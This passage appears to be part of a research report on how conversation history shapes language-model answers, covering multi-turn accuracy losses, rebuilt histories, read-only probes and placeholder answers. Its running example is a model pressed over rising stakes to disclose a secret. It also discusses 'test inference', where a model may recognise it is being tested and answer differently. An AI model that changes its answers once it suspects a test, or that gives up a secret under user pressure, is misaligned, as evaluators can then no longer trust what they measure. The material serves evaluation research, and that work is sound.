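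Models can do much worse on ordinary tasks in a conversation than in a single message. According to *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), the average accuracy of eight models fell by 36 percentage points when the same task arrived in pieces over several turns. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, found losses of 14 to 22 points in five models. Grok 4.5 had the best scores with a single message, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least in conversation. The ranking of models by switch point could likewise differ between fresh queries and conversations.

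The closest evidence on moral questions shows a milder effect. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put questions about healthcare decisions to 19 model configurations, once in a running conversation and once in separate prompts that each contained the full scenario. The largest average shift was on a question about responsibility for behaviour, which scored about 4.4 out of 5 in the conversation and 4.0 in separate prompts. No model's scores moved in a consistent direction across questions. The paper concludes that the format didn't create its main results.

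That is somewhat reassuring, but the paper's questions didn't form a series with rising stakes. Averaging over models also hides shifts in opposite directions. And a shift that hardly matters at a score above 4, a clear yes, could change many answers near a switch point.

Finding out how a model behaves when a user raises the stakes requires studying such conversations. Asking the same question with six amounts is a poor substitute because the questioner never reacts to a refusal. Samanta and colleagues show how much a user's reactions can matter. They gave models the facts of a quarrel from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one version, the models received the facts in neutral pieces, and each model turn contained only "Noted." In the other, a simulated user told the story and responded to the model's replies. The models were less inclined to blame the user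 in the second version, especially early on. Larger models reduced this bias as more of the story came out, but smaller ones largely kept it.

Fresh queries are still useful in such a study. The researcher needs them to tell whether a model that disclosed the secret after a long plea would have disclosed it without the plea.

### Writing the history by hand

Comparing a fresh query with a shared conversation shows how large the carryover is, but not what causes it. To find the cause, researchers can use a *rebuilt history*, a context in which they have chosen or edited the earlier turns. They keep the target question, such as the one about $10,000, the same and change only the text before it.

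The table lists seven versions and the answer each explanation predicts at $10,000. The earlier questions are about $100 and $1,000, amounts at which the model normally holds. "Blanked" means a neutral word replaces each answer.

| Text before the $10,000 question | Anchoring | Consistency effect | Test inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| Earlier questions, answers blanked | shift | no shift | shift |
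| Earlier questions, model's own holds | same as blanked | more holding than blanked | same as blanked |
| Earlier questions, forced yields | same as blanked | more yielding than blanked | same as blanked, unless the odd answers arouse suspicion |
| Earlier questions, holds attributed to another model | same as blanked | about the same as blanked | same as blanked |
| Unrelated filler of the same length | no shift | no shift | little or no shift |
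| Earlier questions starting at $1 instead of $100, answers blanked | different shift from $100 | no shift | same as with $100 |

The version with answers attributed to another model copies the control that Kumaran's team used. The version that starts at $1 helps separate anchoring from test inference, which otherwise predict the same results. Both effects come from the questions, but starting at $1 instead of $100 changes the anchor without making the six questions look any less like a test.

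If the answers are single words, a forced hold is identical to the model's own, so the researcher can write it into the history. If the model reasons before it answers, the researcher should copy its turns from real runs, because invented reasoning may not sound like the model.

An invented set of results shows why the simple comparison isn't enough. Suppose the earlier questions add 0.6 to the logit of yielding at $10,000, whatever the answers were, and the model's own holds subtract 0.8. The model would then disclose in

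- 50 percent of runs with no history
- 65 percent with the earlier questions and blanked answers
- 45 percent with its own holds
- 80 percent with forced yields

The total carryover is a 5-point drop, from 50 to 45 percent. A researcher would need about 1,600 runs of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and with fewer might well report that the conversation makes no difference. But the drop combines a 15-point rise from the questions with a 20-point fall from the answers. About 100 runs of each kind would be enough to detect the fall.

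The model only has to answer the target question, because the rest of the conversation is already written. If every question repeats the full 660-token dilemma, each run of a version with a history takes 2,000 input tokens. Running all seven versions 100 times each takes about 1.27 million input tokens, most of which the service can reuse from its cache.

### Asking without leaving a trace

*BayesBench* uses a related technique to track a model's opinion through a conversation. After each piece of the Reddit story, Samanta and colleagues temporarily added a question about whether the poster was to blame, read the probabilities of the two possible answers, and removed the question before continuing the story. This method, which they call a *read-only probe*, prevents the question and answer from influencing the rest of the conversation.

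Other recent experiments also guard against carryover. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of how AI agents use evidence from earlier in a conversation, restores a saved copy of the conversation before each question. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) checks a model's beliefs while another party tries to persuade it, but leaves those checks out of the conversation history. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), the model says which source is reliable in one query and makes its final choice in another, without seeing its first answer.

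In a stakes series, the researcher could ask about $10,000 as a read-only probe before the first question and again after each answer. The probe stays the same while the history grows, so any change in its answer must come from the history or from noise.

The coin-flip task in *BayesBench* also shows that dividing text into many short turns can change a model's predictions even when its earlier answers are blanked. The models saw up to 100 flips of a biased coin and predicted the next one. Between flips, their turns contained only the word "Noted." The smallest Qwen model (3 billion parameters) was off by 26 percentage points on average when each flip had its own turn, by 15 points when ten flips shared a turn, and by 18 points when all 100 shared one turn. The model's earlier answers can't explain these differences, since they were all the same word. The gap between the formats was smaller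 in larger models, and Samanta and colleagues found no such effect when each turn contained a complete piece of a story. A question that states the whole dilemma should therefore be fairly safe from this effect, but a researcher can check by also running the blanked conversation as a single message.

In another task, predicting film ratings, the researchers filled the model's turn with its own latest guess instead of "Noted." They always used the most probable guess, so the history shows the model's own answers without random variation. The drawback is that, near a switch point, a model with a 51 percent probability of keeping the secret gets the same "No" in its history as a model that is certain.

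### Removing a model's past answers

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) edited the histories of real chats and measured the quality of the next response from four models, including GPT-5.2. They replaced every earlier answer with the words "[Response provided]" in one version and with a one-sentence summary in another. Removing the answers lowered quality modestly, and summaries often led to better responses than the full text did. Removing the user's earlier messages as well lowered it much more, because many messages in a chat make no sense without the ones before. If each question in a rising-stakes series is complete on its own, removing the whole history takes away no facts the model needs.

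The earlier answers in the main comparison came from the collected chats, so another model had often written them, but the transcript presented them as the tested model's own. They were forced answers, in this report's terms. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison in an appendix using each model's own answers, and in that version leaving the answers out often made little difference.

They also looked for *context pollution*, in which a model wrongly carries over something from an earlier answer, such as a code setting that no longer applies. Another model, acting as judge, found this in 104 of 729 responses by GPT-5.2. Huang and colleagues then took the 96 cases in the three most common categories, replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 respond again. The judge found no pollution in the 96 new responses.

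The result makes it unlikely that length alone caused the problems, but it is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can't carry over a setting that is no longer in its context. Some of the 96 problems would probably also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had responded again to the original history, so a fairer test would include that condition.

In one case, GPT-5.2 took their unrelated filler text for its own work, noticed that it was nonsense, and apologized because "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". This side effect matters for the confidence dilemma because the model may become suspicious for a new reason if it finds a passage about an unrelated subject where its answer about the secret should be. Filler in a stakes experiment should therefore consist of ordinary questions with sensible answers.

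Li and colleagues used a shorter replacement, replaying 2,973 conversations with the user's messages unchanged and the word "Acknowledged" in place of every earlier answer. The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100, but the effect varied widely by model and task. DeepSeek V3.2 did 15 points worse without its earlier answers, while the other four models did better. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that required calls to outside tools and fell by 13 points on programming. In a subset of 264 conversations, the length of the replacement made almost no difference. The gain was 6.9 points with the single word and 6.8 points when the word was repeated to match the original length. For a stakes series, these results suggest that a one-word placeholder is usually enough, and that researchers shouldn't assume carryover is similar across models.

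Li and colleagues also replaced one answer at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 151 of them, at least one replacement improved the final result. The position of the replaced answer made little difference, whereas Simhi and colleagues had found that the latest answer has the most influence. But a typical conversation had about six answers to replace, and each replacement gave the model another chance to do better by luck. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the changes with the largest effects twice more, 17 didn't have the same kind of effect every time, even at temperature 0. Experiments with rebuilt histories should therefore also rerun the unedited history to measure how often the answer changes when the preceding text stays the same.
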